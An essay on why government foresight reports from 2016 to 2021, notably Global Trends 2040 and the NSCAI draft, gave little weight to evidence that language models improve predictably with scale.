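# Why Government Foresight Before 2022 Gave Too Little Weight to the Scaling of Large Language Models

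## How foresight reports are made and what was known about scaling by the end of 2021

Strategic foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform policy, whereas forecasting aims to predict one outcome. Many governments have small foresight teams that publish reports on how population, climate, economics and technology might change over a decade or more. Between 2016 and 2021, many of these reports discussed artificial intelligence (AI), but almost none treated the steady improvement of large language models as a main driver of change. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Scaling means improving such a model by increasing its size, training data and computing power together.

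In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat program built on a large language model. In techUK's *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025), the UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science, described the release as a reasonable example of "technology surprise", meaning a disruptive and unexpected development. Yet much of the evidence had been public for years. The failing examined here is underweighting, a milder one than ignorance, in which authors mention a development, or have evidence of it available to them, but give it little weight in their conclusions. Judging whether this happened requires knowing how a foresight team turns evidence into a report and what evidence existed at each date.

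### From scanning to publication

The National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis within the US intelligence community, has published a foresight report, *Global Trends*, every four years since 1997. According to the foreword to the March 2021 edition, the council's analysts reviewed earlier editions for lessons, consulted widely, collected data and commissioned research. They then outlined and drafted the text, and revised it after comments from inside and outside government.

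British government guidance describes the early steps. The Government Office for Science's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies* defines horizon scanning as a technique for systematically identifying threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities. *The Futures Toolkit*, from the same office, groups it with expert surveys and driver mapping among the tools for finding out what is changing. Most of the work is reading for weak signals, which are early and ambiguous signs of a change that could become large. According to the Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts*, analysts sort developments under political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental headings, and draw on academic research, media reports, interviews and scans by other organisations.

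The Government Office for Science's *Futures foresight and horizon scanning finding a way forward* (2018) offered departments a "scan of scans", a set of cards on trends from expert sources, as a starting point for their own scanning. A department that starts there saves a great deal of work but inherits whatever the earlier scans left out. Formal research may also miss emerging issues, which is why the Government Analysis Function recommends non-traditional sources.

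Experts then shorten the list. *Identifying the science and technology dimensions of emerging public policy issues* describes a horizon-scanning exercise in which policymakers, advisers, practitioners, business people and academics drew up a long list of issues and refined it to thirty. They used a modified Delphi survey, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. In the Government Office for Science's *Drivers of technological needs project*, experts scored technical capabilities from 1 (not directly relevant) to 5 (essential), and the project team calculated the mean and standard deviation of each capability's scores. At four workshops, experts then discussed and rescored the ten capabilities whose scores varied most. The final list had 68 entries.

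Such a rule can sideline a minority opinion. Suppose that nine out of ten experts give a capability a 1 and the tenth gives it a 5. The mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 1.2, whereas an even split between 1 and 5 would give a standard deviation of 2. The workshop would therefore discuss the evenly split topic first and might never hear from the lone enthusiast, who may be the only person present to have read the relevant papers, even though the procedure is meant to bring out disagreement. A capability that nobody put on the list at the start gets no score at all.

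Commissioned papers come next or at the same time, and the main themes are usually half settled by the time someone chooses the papers' subjects. Drafting narrows the report further. The National Intelligence Council built its report on four structural forces (demographics, environment, economics and technology), partly because its analysts could project these "with a reasonable degree of confidence". They left less certain material to later chapters and to five scenarios for 2040. Their rules for analysis also required arguments based on data, with proper caveats. Clearance comes last. *Global Trends* gives only the council's own view, not a coordinated position of the intelligence agencies, so the council had more freedom than officials who must write on behalf of a ministry.

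### Where a signal can get lost

Igor Ansoff, a pioneer in the study of corporate strategy, described three filters that an early warning must pass before anyone in an organisation acts on it. Ilmola and Kuusi (2006) summarise them in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*.

The surveillance filter is the set of methods an organisation uses to gather information. In a foresight project, it operates when analysts scan sources and choose whom to consult. If they read other governments' scans and the general press, they will probably miss a result that appears only in a machine learning paper.

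The mentality filter is the set of mental models people use to interpret the information that reaches them. It affects the expert workshops, the choice of papers to commission and the outline of the draft. An official who thinks of AI as a collection of narrow tools, each built for one task, can read about a new language model and classify it as better translation software.

The power filter acts mostly at review and clearance. It reflects the mental models of influential people and takes effect when a signal threatens someone's standing. Managers who would lose importance try to ignore or delay the information.

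Ansoff was writing about companies, so the match with the stages of a government report is an interpretation. It is hard to test because, as Ilmola and Kuusi observe, organisations very seldom record weak signals while filtering them. A published report therefore shows which signals survived but not where the others dropped out. Ilmola and Kuusi's study followed an energy company's strategy process in April and May 2004, using software that captured signals as staff submitted them. Two of their propositions apply directly to foresight workshops, namely that an open question should bring in a wider variety of signals, and that group discussion should deepen the reasoning about each signal while reducing the variety.

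They also borrow from Debackere and Rappa, who studied emerging technologies, the idea that a new technological paradigm tends to arrive in two phases. First a few champions pursue it while their peers are sceptical, and then most of the field changes its mind fairly quickly. A team that consults the field during the first phase will mostly hear from sceptics.

### What the scaling laws established

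A neural network's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that followed, so better predictions mean lower loss.

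Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss fell along a remarkably regular curve. For a model with plenty of data and full training, they fitted

L(N) = (Nc/N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that merely encode the vocabulary and word positions) and Nc is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. A formula of this kind, which relates a model's prediction error to its size, data or compute, is a scaling law. The team fitted similar ones for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. Each holds only while the other ingredients are not in short supply.

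OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. Its GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion, or about 117 times as many. The constant cancels when one loss is divided by the other:

L(GPT-3) / L(GPT-2) = (1/117)^0.076 ≈ 0.70

The formula therefore gives a loss about 30% lower, down from roughly 2.3 to 1.6 units per token. This is like going from a choice among ten equally likely tokens to a choice among five. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured, because OpenAI did not train GPT-3 until its loss stopped falling.

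By the same arithmetic, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes some 9,000 times as many parameters. The design of the network hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues could vary the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. For anyone thinking about the next twenty years, this was arguably the more important finding, because it meant that a company could improve its models by spending more money, without waiting for a new idea.

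Predicting a larger model's loss did not reveal which skills it would have. Loss is an average over every kind of text, and any one skill accounts for a tiny part of that average. Kaplan and colleagues raised this themselves, and compared it to economic growth, whose smooth total gives no hint of the particular inventions behind it. GPT-3's results on three-digit addition soon provided an example. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version 8%, and the full model 80%. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper partly for policymakers, drew attention to these results and compared the situation to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day.

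*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) later softened this point. It combined results from many models and found that several abilities thought to appear suddenly follow a smooth S-shaped curve. Researchers can often predict the steep part of that curve from models that barely beat chance. Analysts writing foresight reports in 2020 did not have this method. They could have defended the claim that language models would keep getting better at predicting text, but they could not have said with any confidence that the models would learn to write software or pass examinations.

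The 2020 scaling law also contained a mistake. It implied that developers should spend a larger compute budget mainly on bigger models, with 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data for ten times the compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attribute the difference largely to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the steps taken in training shrink. The 2020 team had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be, and many of its models were very small. To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had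 280 billion parameters, and did better across a large range of tests. The correction appeared in March 2022, too late for the reports in question. It changed the recommended balance between parameters and data but not the central claim that loss falls predictably with scale.

### The public signals in order

All the main steps were public when they happened, though not equally easy for an outsider to read.

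- June 2017. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the network design behind all the models discussed here. Recurrent networks, the previous standard, work through a text one position at a time, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains why that makes training hard to spread across many processors: each step has to wait for the one before. A transformer compares all positions at once, though the cost grows with the square of the text's length. The authors presented it mainly as a translation result. They trained their best model in 3.5 days on eight graphics processors and beat the previous English-to-German record. A careful non-specialist could have concluded that machine translation was getting better and cheaper, and hardly anything more.

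- December 2017. Joel Hestness and colleagues published a paper whose title, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*, gave away the finding. Researchers still cite it, for instance in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). Ganguli and colleagues credit this line of work with first noticing that translation and speech recognition improve smoothly as models grow. An official who came across it would have had a weak signal in the strict sense, with no product or famous result attached.

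- February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 in plain English. The company had trained it only to predict the next word, with over ten times the parameters and data of its predecessor, and it could write coherent paragraphs and make a start on translation, summarisation and answering questions. The post stated the hypothesis openly: "we can expect performance to increase further with more compute and data". It also suggested that governments measure the progress of such systems. But OpenAI withheld the full model for fear of misuse, and that was the easier story to tell. The coverage in MIT Technology Review later that year dealt with the staged release and possible malicious uses. A non-specialist could have concluded that convincing machine-written text was coming, with disinformation as the obvious worry. A close reader would also have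 noticed one system doing several jobs that nobody had trained it for.

- January 2020. The scaling-law paper is mathematical, but its opening summary is not difficult, and the authors write there that they "expect that larger language models will perform better". Someone with technical help could have concluded that improvement would continue for as long as developers kept paying for it, at least for a while, and that they now had a reason to pay.

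- May 2020. GPT-3 made the case concrete. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, found that the power law linking loss to compute held, with small deviations, over another two orders of magnitude. They tested the model mostly by few-shot learning, in which the user types a handful of examples and the model continues the pattern without any retraining. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several, and the second figure matched or beat systems that developers had tuned for the task. About 80 Americans tried to tell its short news articles from real ones and were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. From this point the claim that one model could do many jobs, and did them better as it grew, no longer needed a specialist to interpret it.

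- February and March 2021. Summaries for general readers had caught up. At a workshop on GPT-3, which *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records, participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data, and several expected the trend to continue in much larger ones. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gave the model's size, explained few-shot learning and charted average accuracy over 42 tests rising with scale. It came out in March, the same month as the American *Global Trends*. A team that consulted nothing more technical than this annual survey would have met the argument.

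- July 2021. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, described Codex, a GPT model with further training on public software. It solved 28.8% of 164 new programming problems at the first attempt, where GPT-3 solved none. Given 100 attempts per problem, it found a working answer to 70.2%. Scale was not the whole reason, since Codex had 12 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3, and a version with 300 million beat a general model twenty times its size. A relative of Codex already powered GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant. The reasonable conclusion was that these models could enter skilled work, and that the time from research result to product was now about a year.

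- August 2021. More than a hundred researchers, most of them at Stanford University, put their names to a long report. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, called the rise of large adaptable models a "paradigm shift" and wrote that scale is what makes them powerful. They noted that nobody had trained GPT-3 for few-shot learning or anticipated it. They were just as frank that the field lacked a clear understanding of when the models fail and what they can do. A non-specialist could now cite a large academic group for the proposition that AI had changed direction.

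The evidence for scaling was thus weak until early 2019 and still ambiguous through most of that year. It became strong for specialists in January 2020 and for attentive outsiders sometime between that summer and the following spring. A report that went to press in 2017 or 2018 can hardly be faulted for missing it. A report published in 2021 can fairly be questioned for doing so, although its authors may have done most of their scanning before GPT-3 existed.

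### Reasons for doubt at the time

A sensible reader in 2021 could have known all this and still not expected what followed, and some of the best reasons for caution came from the people who built the models. Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling pure text prediction was "likely to hit limits". Their training method weighted every token equally, regardless of its importance. GPT-3 had no experience of the physical world and had difficulty with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. It was trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. Even the largest version did little better than chance on some tests that required it to compare two sentences. They thought something else would probably be necessary, perhaps learning from human feedback or from images.

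Outside critics went further. Earlier in 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had argued that adding orders of magnitude of hardware and data was the wrong path. They cited a test of long-range reading comprehension on which doubling model size between two recent systems had yielded a gain of only 1.5%. GPT-3 then beat the record on that test by 8 points without examples in the prompt and by 18 with them. This answered their objection about the test but did not settle whether scaling was the wrong path. Some worried that the model had seen test questions in its training data, and Brown and colleagues admitted that a software bug had left some overlap. When they rescored the model on only the questions they could confirm were clean, most results barely changed.

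A more technical doubt was whether the scaling laws would continue to hold. Text contains some irreducible unpredictability, so the curve has to flatten eventually. Kaplan and colleagues also found that two of their formulas contradicted each other at about 10,000 petaflop-days of compute (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations), and they expected the laws to fail at or before that point. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. In January 2020 they described the point as many orders of magnitude away. But training Gopher, which DeepMind presented in 2021, took 5.76 × 10^23 operations according to Hoffmann and colleagues, or about 6,700 petaflop-days. A well-informed sceptic could therefore have argued at the end of 2021 that the largest models were about to reach the point where the laws would fail. The contradiction turned out to arise mostly from the slow growth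 of data in the original recipe, and the corrected recipe, in which data grows much faster, mostly removes it.

The usefulness of large models was also in doubt. They were expensive and awkward to run, and their longer passages contained contradictions. A tool that produces nonsense one time in a hundred still needs a person to check its output. When Brown and colleagues asked professional threat analysts about advanced hostile groups, the analysts had seen no discernible change in operations since GPT-2 and judged that language models might not be worth a significant investment. A security ministry that asked the same question would have received similar advice.

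These objections concern how far scaling would go and how useful the results would be, not whether the trend existed. The National Intelligence Council used its scenarios "to widen the aperture", not to predict, and a possibility need only be plausible and consequential to be included in one. By the middle of 2021, the continued scaling of language models was both, even for a reader who took every doubt above seriously.

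The trend continued. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still sets out the power laws of 2020, in which each doubling of model or dataset size lowers the loss by only a few percent. It attributes large models such as GPT-3 to the advice that came with those laws. Textbooks now cover the transformer. *Deep Learning for Physicists*, for example, goes from linear regression to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

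## What government reports said about AI, and what they left out

Four questions help to show how much weight a report gave to language models. Did it mention them? Did it treat compute or model size as a driver of progress? Did it allow for systems between narrow AI, which performs one task, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks? Did any of this affect its conclusions? A report that mentions language models but leaves its conclusions unchanged was written by people who had seen the evidence, while one that never mentions them may not have been.

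Some of the best-known reports came out too early to be a fair test of whether governments gave scaling too little weight. The UK Ministry of Defence published *Global Strategic Trends* in October 2018, four months before OpenAI announced GPT-2. The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System, through which the EU institutions do joint foresight, published *Global Trends to 2030* in April 2019, two months after the announcement. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy ran a large Delphi survey that same year. All three preceded the scaling-law paper of January 2020, so if any of them left out scaling, that would mostly reflect the evidence available at the time. In the Japanese survey, experts were also asked when particular developments would arrive, a format poorly suited to steady improvement, which has no single arrival date.

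That leaves a NATO report from March 2020, published between the scaling-law paper and GPT-3, and two American reports from March 2021, ten months after GPT-3. The documentary evidence against government foresight therefore comes mostly from two American bodies writing at about the same time, and is narrower than the number of reports from the period might suggest.

One of the two is *Global Trends 2040*, the National Intelligence Council's long-range report, published under the name of its parent body, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The other is the January 2021 *Draft Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created in 2018. The draft contains some of the commission's plainest statements about where AI was going.

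| | ODNI, technology chapter | NSCAI, January draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | No mention in the section on AI | Two citations of the GPT-3 paper |
| Compute or model size as a driver | One passing reference to computing | Compute as a cost and a supply risk |
| Room between narrow AI and AGI | Only in the wording of a definition | One sentence on gradual progress |
| Consequences of language models | None specific to them | Translation and conversation, with no change to the research outlook |

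### Global Trends 2040

The council gave AI about two pages in a chapter that also covers biotechnology, new materials and connected devices. It defined AI as a range from narrow AI, "designed to solve specific problems", to AGI, which may one day match or exceed a person's ability to understand and learn.

A chart of machine intelligence from 1970 to 2060 illustrates the definition. The narrow side includes aircraft autopilot, antilock brakes, email spam filters, voice recognition, facial recognition and autonomous vehicles, all labelled "perform one specific task". AGI appears beyond them, with the note that its "emergence and capability are unclear".

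The chart has no category between AI that does one specific task and AGI, so in March 2021 a reader could not have placed GPT-3, which did many jobs but was far from matching a person. The council's definition mentions a range, which leaves room for intermediate systems, but the council named none. This was a serious oversimplification for a twenty-year outlook. With only two categories, the only question left about AI's future was whether and when AGI would arrive, and the council sensibly answered that nobody knew. A middle category would have raised the more tractable question of how much more general existing systems were likely to become by 2025 or 2030.

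The council attributed progress to simultaneous increases in "high-quality data, computing capability, and high-speed communication links". This is the only reference to computing in the section on AI. Data has its own subsection, "Data Will Be King", in which the council predicted advantages for those already investing in ways to "acquire, classify, store, and monetize data". The emphasis on data was reasonable, since data is one of the three ingredients of scaling. But most of GPT-3's training text came from the public web, where many organisations could have collected it, while few could afford the computing. A government that followed the chapter might well have looked after its databases and paid little attention to who owned the largest clusters of processors.

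The council's section on AI has no figures apart from dates, though the council used numbers elsewhere in the chapter. It cited estimates that connected devices would rise from 10 billion in 2018 to 64 billion in 2025, and that new mobile networks could support a million devices per square kilometre, up from 60,000. It also wrote that biotechnology might affect 20% of global economic activity by 2040. Yet the growth of language models was among the better measured trends of the time. OpenAI's largest language model had grown 117-fold in fifteen months, while the estimate for connected devices implies growth of about 30% a year. Kaplan and colleagues had also published a formula for predicting how much such growth would improve a model's performance.

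### The National Security Commission on AI

The commission is the more instructive case because AI was its only subject and it noticed GPT-3 early. In its October 2020 *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations*, NSCAI pointed to an AI text generator whose output read as though a person had written it, and took this as a sign of a sudden jump in what AI could do.

By January 2021 the jump had become a supporting detail in the commission's draft, which cites the GPT-3 paper in two footnotes. One supports a passage on how hard it is to forecast AI, in which the commission remarked that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems whose text was almost indistinguishable from human prose. The other belongs to a table of current applications, where the commission noted that such systems could answer questions, write meaningful text and generate code from verbal descriptions.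 It also cited a press report about an app that builds websites from users' descriptions. The entry sits between crop forecasting and traffic planning. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the published version of the chapter, keeps the passage on forecasting and its footnote.

The GPT-3 paper was an odd choice to illustrate unpredictability, because Brown and colleagues also reported in it that the scaling law still held for much larger models. The commission cited the paper's surprising results but left out this trend. The omission was partly excusable, since the particular skills that came with scale did surprise people, including the researchers. The commission also expected progress to continue, and wrote that there was "no AI slowdown in sight". But it based this on rising investment and research spending, and did not explain what effect more spending would have on a model.

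NSCAI wrote that the next decade of research would "likely be defined by efforts to incorporate existing knowledge", along with new ways of learning and more robust, general and trustworthy systems. It put human-machine teaming, in which people and AI systems share a task, at the forefront. It also expected better hybrid methods, which combine neural networks with explicit rules or scientific knowledge, and more explainable AI, whose workings a person can inspect. The chapter lists five research frontiers (teaming, novel ways of learning, edge computing, reasoning and more general AI), but making models larger is not among them.

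Almost all the details in the draft point away from scaling. New learning methods would reduce "dependence on vast data sets". One aim, according to a footnote, was to avoid many of the calculations that make training slow. Edge computing would let phones and other small devices run complex models on specialised chips, without sending data to a remote computer. To give AI common sense, NSCAI looked to advances in language understanding and to ontologies, which are structured catalogues of concepts and the relations between them. It cited Cyc, a knowledge base that people had been building largely by hand since the 1980s. The commission expected AI to improve while using less data and less computation, often on smaller machines, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found that language models improved with more data, more computation and larger model size.

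One footnote in the chapter shows how little the GPT-3 paper had changed the general picture of AI. It lists limitations of current machine learning, including that developers train models for narrow tasks, that the models do not generalise to related problems, and that they need large amounts of labelled data (examples that people have tagged with the right answer). This was a fair description of most systems in use in early 2021, but not of GPT-3, which the commission cited two footnotes later. GPT-3 had learned from unlabelled text and could take on new tasks without retraining, but the main text of the chapter follows the older description.

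The commission also described the future that its research outlook implied. Its example from language was real-time translation for obscure languages, with a footnote to a 1997 speech-translation project. But the draft also said that researchers were pursuing advances in language understanding to build systems that could "summarize complex inputs and engage through human-like conversation". This is a good description of ChatGPT, twenty-two months before its release. The commission presented such systems as components of human-machine teams, and did not suggest that they might become a mass product or the way most people would encounter AI.

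The commission discussed compute mostly as something that a country or a university might lack. In its draft, it ranked talent as "the most essential requirement" for AI because people create all the other elements. It warned that the computing power and data needed for the most advanced research were making it harder for universities and smaller companies to compete, and that the United States depended on Asian manufacturers for its most advanced chips. In its final report, it recommended $35 billion in federal investment and incentives for domestic production. Someone convinced by the scaling laws would also have favoured this policy, but the commission reached it mainly out of concern for supply and access, and did not argue that the largest computers would produce the most capable models.

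NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* drops language models altogether, though it discusses deepfakes, disinformation, chips and access to compute. The full report runs to more than 750 pages, and many of the officials it was meant for will have read little beyond the summary.

### Two sentences from the January draft

Two statements in the draft have aged badly. In the introduction, the commission wrote that Americans were fortunate because the AI revolution "is not a strategic surprise". It argued that people were already feeling AI's effects in daily life and could "anticipate how research progress will translate into real world applications" before the full consequences for national security arrived. Later in the draft, it wrote that breakthroughs in more general AI "are decades away and in no way guaranteed".

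Both remarks are easy to quote unfairly. The one about surprise concerned AI as a whole and was meant to persuade Congress that there was still time to act. The one about decades concerned systems with human-like general abilities, and the commission used it to argue for more research on them. In the preceding sentence, the commission wrote that such systems would have enormous economic, social and security effects. Both remarks also come from a draft that the commissioners could still revise, so they show what the commission was prepared to consider in January 2021 better than they show its settled view. In its final report, the commission acknowledged that AGI could be dangerous and called for research on value alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people actually want.

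Still, the reasoning behind the second statement bears directly on scaling. The commission described two views of how general AI might come about, either through specific breakthroughs or through steady gains "along one or more dimensions of skills". Unlike the council's chart, the gradual view left room for something like GPT-3. But the commission added that on either view, general AI would require significant progress in the research areas it had listed. Larger models were not on that list, so the commission was in effect judging that scaling would not be enough. Many researchers agreed at the time, and Brown and colleagues partly agreed. The commission did not say that it was taking sides, and readers could not have learned from the text that anyone disagreed.

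### NATO's report of March 2020

Reding and Eaton (2020) wrote *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040* for military planners before GPT-3. They named eight areas of technology that could disrupt NATO over twenty years, and expected AI and four others to do so soonest, within five to ten years. They presented AI mainly in combination with data and autonomy, with cheap sensors and autonomous vehicles or software giving commanders a "decision advantage". They expected advanced military technologies to be intelligent, interconnected, distributed and digital.

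The word "distributed" reflects Reding and Eaton's expectation that computation would spread into many small devices, much as the commission expected with edge computing. Reding and Eaton also expected technology in general to become cheap and globally available. The scaling laws implied that much of the training, at least, would be concentrated, since whoever could pay for the largest run would get the best model. AI can be both

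concentrated and distributed, because a company can train a model in one place and run it in many. But a planner who thought only about the spread of AI would have been watching drones and sensors, and would have had little reason to watch a handful of companies in California.

Reding and Eaton's rating methods may have made a trend like this hard to see. They rated the attention each technology received, partly from web searches and partly from the Gartner hype cycle, a consultancy's model of how enthusiasm rises, collapses and recovers. They rated maturity on NASA's nine-step scale, which runs from basic principles to a system proven in use. These ratings describe a technology's state at one point in time, but the case for language models in March 2020 rested on how quickly and regularly they were improving. Reding and Eaton also set out to consider the rate of development and to estimate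 when each technology would mature, so they could have used such evidence if somebody had supplied it. That was unlikely so soon, because the paper on scaling laws was two months old and the internal technology summaries among their sources were current as of February 2019, the month OpenAI announced GPT-2.

### The defence that foresight is not prediction

People who write foresight reports can answer this kind of criticism by pointing out that prediction is hard. Reding and Eaton wrote that foresight "does not attempt to predict the future in detail", which they called difficult at best and impossible at worst. The council also warned that timelines are uncertain and that the path from basic science to an important application is hard to see. In its *Final Report*, NSCAI compared assessing AI at a single point in time to catching lightning in a bottle.

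The defence is right on many points. The reports could not reasonably have been expected to name ChatGPT or the month of its release, and their broad picture has held up well. The council expected AI to transform almost all industries, to create some kinds of work and eliminate others, and to benefit almost every aspect of life. It noted that the time from developing a technology to deploying it was shrinking from decades to years. ODNI's *Technology*, the web edition of the chapter, warned that "manufactured, or synthetic media could further distort truth and reality", and that the effects could dwarf existing problems with disinformation. The council also expected companies and other organisations to use deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) in marketing and to advance their own accounts of events. The commission noted that anyone could download deepfake tools. A government that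 had prepared for all this would have been better placed in 2023 than most were.

Even if the reports got the consequences right, the mechanism matters because a government that understands it knows what to watch. "AI will transform industries" was as true in 2016 as in 2021, so officials couldn't use it to judge whether the change was near. The scaling laws offered indicators that they could have checked every few months: the size of the largest models, the cost of training them, and how their test scores rose. The laws also showed which organisations had the means to continue. The reports' treatment of synthetic media has the same weakness. Its examples are mostly video and targeted messages, which would have prepared a reader for forged recordings more than for a machine that could write an essay, a legal letter or a computer program on request.

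Another difficulty with the defence is that the council and the commission did make predictions. The council wrote that greater connectivity "almost certainly will increase" the vulnerability of people and governments, and it forecast orders of magnitude more devices by 2040. The commission said what would probably define a decade of research, and its draft gave a timescale for general AI. Having made such statements, they cannot explain the omission of a trend by saying that prediction was no part of their work. The defence applies much better to a possibility they described and rated too low than to one they did not describe, because foresight is supposed to lay out the possibilities.

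### Whether officials should have been surprised

This analysis was written with knowledge of what happened later, so it is subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that a known outcome was easier to foresee than it was. The bias affects which questions people ask about the old reports as well as how they judge them. The 2021 reports seem inadequate to a reader looking for language models, but prescient to one looking for synthetic media.

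Nikki Ikani, Aviva Guttmann and Christoph Meyer (2020) proposed a method for such cases in *An Analytical Framework for Postmortems of European Foreign Policy*, which they wrote with wars and crises in mind. In outline, an investigator first establishes how surprised people were, and in what respect. The investigator then works out how well those people could reasonably have done, given the difficulty of the case and the means they had, and then looks for causes. This order helps the investigator avoid judging people by what became known only later.

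All the bodies discussed here had said in print that AI would be very important, but they were surprised by which kind of AI mattered and how soon. The best evidence is the Government Office for Science's statement in 2025 that ChatGPT was a reasonable example of a technology surprise. The statement carries some weight because the office teaches foresight to the rest of the British government and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But it came from one office, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, and was about a product. It does not establish what officials in other countries expected in 2021, or whether the steady improvement behind the product surprised them as much as its popularity did.

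After the American commission closed, its chairman, Eric Schmidt, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue its work. SCSP's *Generative AI* (2023) describes large language models as potentially the most significant of recent technological advances, "a step change in AI's capabilities" and a fundamentally different path for the field. The commission had noted a similar jump in its October 2020 report, but in its later final report it expected AI to develop differently over the decade. SCSP is a private organisation, so its report is not an official admission, but it shows how far opinion had moved among people close to the commission.

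What one could reasonably have expected differs from report to report. The British, European and Japanese reports of 2018 and 2019 came before the strong evidence for scaling. Reding and Eaton had at most two months to consider that evidence. The council had ten months after GPT-3, but its report covered the whole world over twenty years, and AI was one of dozens of topics. Its omission was fairly minor, and a sentence or two would have fixed it. The commission (NSCAI) had the most time to spend on the subject and the best access to experts. It reported that its members and staff took part in hundreds of discussions with technologists, academics and others. It also cited the relevant paper.

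The strongest criticism that the documents support is that the commission's list of research frontiers was incomplete, whether or not scaling went on to succeed. In early 2021 a leading laboratory was betting heavily on larger models and had published results that encouraged it to continue. A survey of the frontiers of AI needed to include that bet even if it was going to fail. Suppose that scaling had stalled in 2021, as Brown and colleagues thought it eventually might, and that hybrid methods had then taken the lead. The commission's outlook would now look shrewd, and hardly anybody would mind the gap in the council's chart, but the commission's list would still have left out a major line of research.

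The stricter criticism that the reports should have made scaling their central expectation depends on hindsight. Informed people disagreed in 2021 about how capable larger models would become, and a report that relied entirely on scaling would have been poor foresight, even though it would have turned out right.

No government appears to have published a post-mortem on how its foresight reports treated language models. The Government Office for Science came closest, with a statement that acknowledged the surprise but did not examine any particular report. There is therefore no official account of which drafts mentioned scaling, who read them, or why the authors preferred other material. Any explanation has to start from public information, such as the names of the people the authors consulted.

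## Who was consulted, and what those experts believed

There is good evidence that most AI academics doubted that larger language models would lead very far. There is much weaker evidence that foresight teams consulted these academics, at least for *Global Trends 2040*, which has a long published list of contributors. Both claims must be true for a common explanation of the missing trend to be right, namely that foresight reports passed on the doubts of the academics who advised them.

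### The names behind Global Trends 2040

The choice of outsiders matters more for a twenty-year outlook than for most intelligence work. Gregory Treverton, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council, wrote in June 2021 that secret information hardly helps analysts looking more than a year or so ahead, so they have to rely on what other people know.

ODNI's report acknowledges 112 outside contributors, not counting those who managed the scenario process and the design. The list mostly gives only names, and a few are hard to identify, so sorting them by field takes some judgement. Roughly 80 study international relations, foreign policy or the politics of a particular country or region, among them John Mearsheimer, Robert Jervis and Francis Fukuyama. Most of the others are economists, demographers, historians, sociologists or scholars of religion, with a few specialists in health and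 climate. Nine people appear in two of the roles below.

| Role | People named | With a background in machine learning, data science or AI forecasting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workshops and feedback over three years | 39 | Possibly Matt Daniels |
| Review of early drafts and outlines | 26 | Jason Matheny, Jeff Alstott |
| Papers, workshops and presentations | 38 | James Manyika, DJ Patil |
| Regional outlooks | 18 | None |

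Matheny is the clearest exception. He had directed the agency that funds research for the US intelligence community, including large forecasting tournaments, and had then founded a centre at Georgetown University that studies AI and security. The "Jeff Alsott" on the list is almost certainly Jeff Alstott, who managed research programmes at the same agency. Manyika, then at the consultancy McKinsey, trained in robotics and AI, and Patil had been the US government's first chief data scientist. Daniels is a fifth if he is the Georgetown researcher of that name who writes about AI and national power. None of the five was building large language models, and even with Daniels included they make up under 5% of the contributors, a smaller share than those who study religion.

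At least two people who followed AI closely, Matheny and Alstott, reviewed drafts and outlines. Their comments are not public. They may have raised the scaling of language models and failed to persuade the report's writers, or they may never have mentioned it. It is also unclear how much influence reviewers had. Scowcroft Group's *National Intelligence Council Releases “Global Trends 2040” Report for Biden Team* (2021) describes one reviewer, the firm's own Kevin Nealer, as a "contributor/editor", which suggests that some reviewers did more than comment.

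The list is also incomplete, because the council thanked only those whose help had been particularly important. It held discussions at ten universities, including Stanford, and computer scientists may well have spoken there. It also commissioned research from fourteen organisations, including RAND, the Brookings Institution and Oxford Economics. None of them was an AI laboratory, though some had staff who worked on AI policy.

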